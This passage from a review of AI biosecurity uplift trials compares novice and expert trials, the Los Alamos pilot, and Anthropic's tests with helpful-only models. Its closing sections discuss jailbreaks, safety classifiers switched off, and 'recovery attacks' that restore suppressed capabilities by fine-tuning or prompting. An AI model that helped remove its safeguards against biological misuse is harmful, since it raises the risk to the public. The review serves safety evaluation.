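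The models are also out of date. Most of the trial used mid-2025 systems such as o3, Gemini 2.5 and Claude Opus 4, and GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 became available only in the last weeks. In a post for METR, one of the trial's co-authors puts its cost at $1.9 million and proposes running such trials about twice a year, because companies often have only days or weeks between finishing a model and releasing it. The internet-only results should stay useful longer than the rest, and later trials can use them to decide how many people to recruit.

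### The Los Alamos pilot

Before Active Site's results came out, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) reported a much smaller trial at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States. Ten employees with no laboratory experience attempted a common three-day procedure in which bacteria produce a harmless protein. Five of them, chosen at random, could use ChatGPT o1 and the internet, while the other five could use only the internet.

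On the first attempt, three of the five people with the model succeeded, compared with one of the five without it. If the model had no effect, a lead at least this large would occur about a quarter of the time. Staff also helped people who got stuck, which makes the model's effect harder to isolate. After a second attempt, four people with the model had succeeded. The total for the group without it is unclear, because the paper reports one success on the first attempt and one more on the second but gives the total as three.

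The researchers' observations are more useful than these counts. While they were designing the study, volunteers using an earlier version of ChatGPT that could handle video and sound frequently got instructions to press a red button on equipment that didn't have one. The o1 version did not seem to make this mistake, but its long answers slowed people down. A benchmark of written questions would probably not reveal either problem.

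Romero-Severson and colleagues recommend choosing a task that almost nobody can complete without the model, because a task that most controls can do leaves little room for improvement. In Active Site's trial, however, very few people in either group completed the core tasks, which makes a moderate difference between the groups hard to detect.

### Trials with trained biologists

Trained people should be better at judging a model's advice. In its April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic describes a trial in which biologists with doctorate-level training but no weapons background had 16 hours to write a protocol for a difficult virology procedure. Graders checked each protocol for 18 kinds of critical failure, any one of which would make the procedure fail.

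The 12 biologists who used Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 critical failures. The six who had only the internet did significantly worse, which is evidence that the model helped. Comparisons between models are less certain. The ten who used an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 6.6 critical failures, but a group using the still older Opus 4.5 averaged 5.6, perhaps because it had four days to fit in the work instead of three.

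Nobody produced a complete protocol, and the best one had two critical failures. An average of 4.3 critical failures means that a protocol passed about 76% of the 18 checks. If failures were independent, a writer with that pass rate on each check would pass all 18 only 0.7% of the time. Real failures are not independent, so the calculation is rough, but it shows how a plan can be mostly right and still almost certain to fail. Anthropic adds that even a perfect protocol would be hard for experts to carry out.

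The model also wrote five protocols as an agent, without a participant, and these averaged 4.0 critical failures. As in the study of novices, involving a person brought no visible advantage, though five protocols are too few to support a firmer conclusion.

In a second exercise, ten biologists tried to plan a catastrophic scenario with help from Mythos Preview. Graders judged that no plan was both greatly improved by the model and likely to succeed. They considered the results similar to those from earlier models, so the exercise gives little evidence that higher benchmark scores meant better plans.

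Anthropic reported in June that seven chemists using Claude Mythos 5 did significantly better than three using only the internet. With a control group that small, one unusually weak participant could account for much of the difference. In a separate exercise, five teams, each with a biologist, an operations expert and an experienced user of language models, reported moderate to high uplift. But all their plans had critical gaps, and self-reported uplift is weaker evidence than the quality of the work.

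Anthropic drew its strongest signal from a beneficial task, protecting crops from a hypothetical plant disease. Six teams each paired a biologist with a language-model expert. Three teams had plant disease expertise, and the other three had a general microbiologist. Two of the generalist teams beat all three specialist teams, which Anthropic took as a sign that the model had cancelled out the specialists' advantage. But generalist teams would take the top two places by chance one time in five. Every team had the model, so the exercise could not measure how much the model helped.

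Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 reports a repeat of the exercise with five teams. This time the specialists scored slightly higher, but graders could not reliably tell specialist teams from generalist ones. Together, the exercises suggest that a generalist with a strong model can come close to a specialist on a written plan. The specialists still contributed, as one specialist team noticed a drawback in its design that the model had not mentioned.

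### Novices or experts

Some critics think the novice trials study the wrong people. Experts know what to ask and can recognise a poor answer, so they should benefit from a better model before novices do. Trained people might have had the same help for a year or more before a trial found clear uplift in novices. Some past attackers were also trained. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had members with graduate degrees in science, and a senior American biodefence researcher probably sent the anthrax letters of 2001.

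The tests of Mythos 5.1 support the first part of this argument. Anthropic observed that users who knew how to challenge the model caught its errors more often, while others carried the errors into their plans.

The usual reply is that novices are far more numerous. The expected number of successful attacks from a group is

successes = people in the group × share who would try × chance of success

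If one person in a million would try, a country with 300 million people, 200,000 of them with biology doctorates, would have about 300 novices and 0.2 experts who try. To account for as many expected successes as the novices, the experts would each need a chance of success 1,500 times as high. That is impossible if novices succeed 1% of the time, but if novices succeed once in 100,000 attempts, experts would need only a 1.5% chance.

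Nobody has measured these chances. Active Site's 6.6% can't serve as the novice figure, because it covers simplified, harmless tasks in a laboratory that somebody else had equipped. Experts might also be more or less inclined to try than other people, and an expert's success might do more damage. The large number of novices is a good reason to keep testing them, but it doesn't show which group poses the greater risk.

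The relevant measure of a model is how much it raises each group's chance of success. In the Active Site trial, it raised novices' chance of success in a laboratory by an estimated factor of about 1.4, with an interval that includes no effect. The 2026 trials with biologists and chemists ended in written plans, so they give no comparable figure. The Active Site result therefore gives no reassurance about people with training.

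The co-author writing for METR wants researchers to start piloting expert trials now, but warns that they are harder to run. Success in original research is harder to define than success in an established procedure. Experts are also difficult to recruit, and they differ so much that two small groups may not be comparable. One remedy is to give each expert two matched tasks in random order, one with the model and one without. Each expert is then compared with themselves, so the trial needs fewer people to detect an effect.

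### Which models the participants used

The trials differed in how freely the models would answer.

| Trial | Models | Safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Several commercial models from 2025 | In place |
| Romero-Severson and colleagues | ChatGPT o1 | Of little importance, since the task was harmless |
| Hong and colleagues | Leading models from three companies, mid-2025 | Safety classifiers switched off |
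| Anthropic, April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | Helpful-only version |
| Anthropic, June 2026 | Claude Mythos 5 | Helpful-only version for the uplift trials |

In the first of these studies, 89.6% of the participants who had models gave no indication of difficulty with safeguards. The paper's abstract puts this more strongly, stating that participants reported little difficulty. The figure comes from an analysis of what participants wrote about their work, so it includes anyone who met a refusal but didn't mention it. Still, it suggests that the commercial models would answer many of the questions in these tests anyway.

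None of these trials tested a model restored by a recovery attack, and searches found no published trial that did. Some participants in the first study may have persuaded a model to answer after it refused, but the researchers did not compare a jailbroken model with an ordinary one. The trials are therefore only indirect evidence about the effects of restored accuracy, and how relevant they are depends on the attack.

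The helpful-only trials best represent a model whose refusals an attacker has removed by fine-tuning, which reduces accuracy only slightly. It is less certain how well they represent a model jailbroken through the prompt, because the user may have to keep the jailbreak working for hours and accuracy can fall further on multi-step tasks. They are least representative of an unlearned model that picks correct answers again but explains them badly, and would probably overstate how much such a model helps.

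Real attackers also often have an option that an internet-only control group lacks. Someone who couldn't restore one model could often use another, including a recent open-weight one. Comparison with an internet-only group therefore measures what language models contribute in total, which may be much more than any one restored model adds.

A direct test would use harmless tasks and give three groups the same model, one before suppression, one after suppression and one after restoration. Researchers would need more than 300 participants per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in completion from 6.6% to 12% at the usual 5% significance threshold. Active Site had about 76 per group. A task more like growing cells, where 55% of people succeeded without models and 69% with them, would need only about 150 per group.
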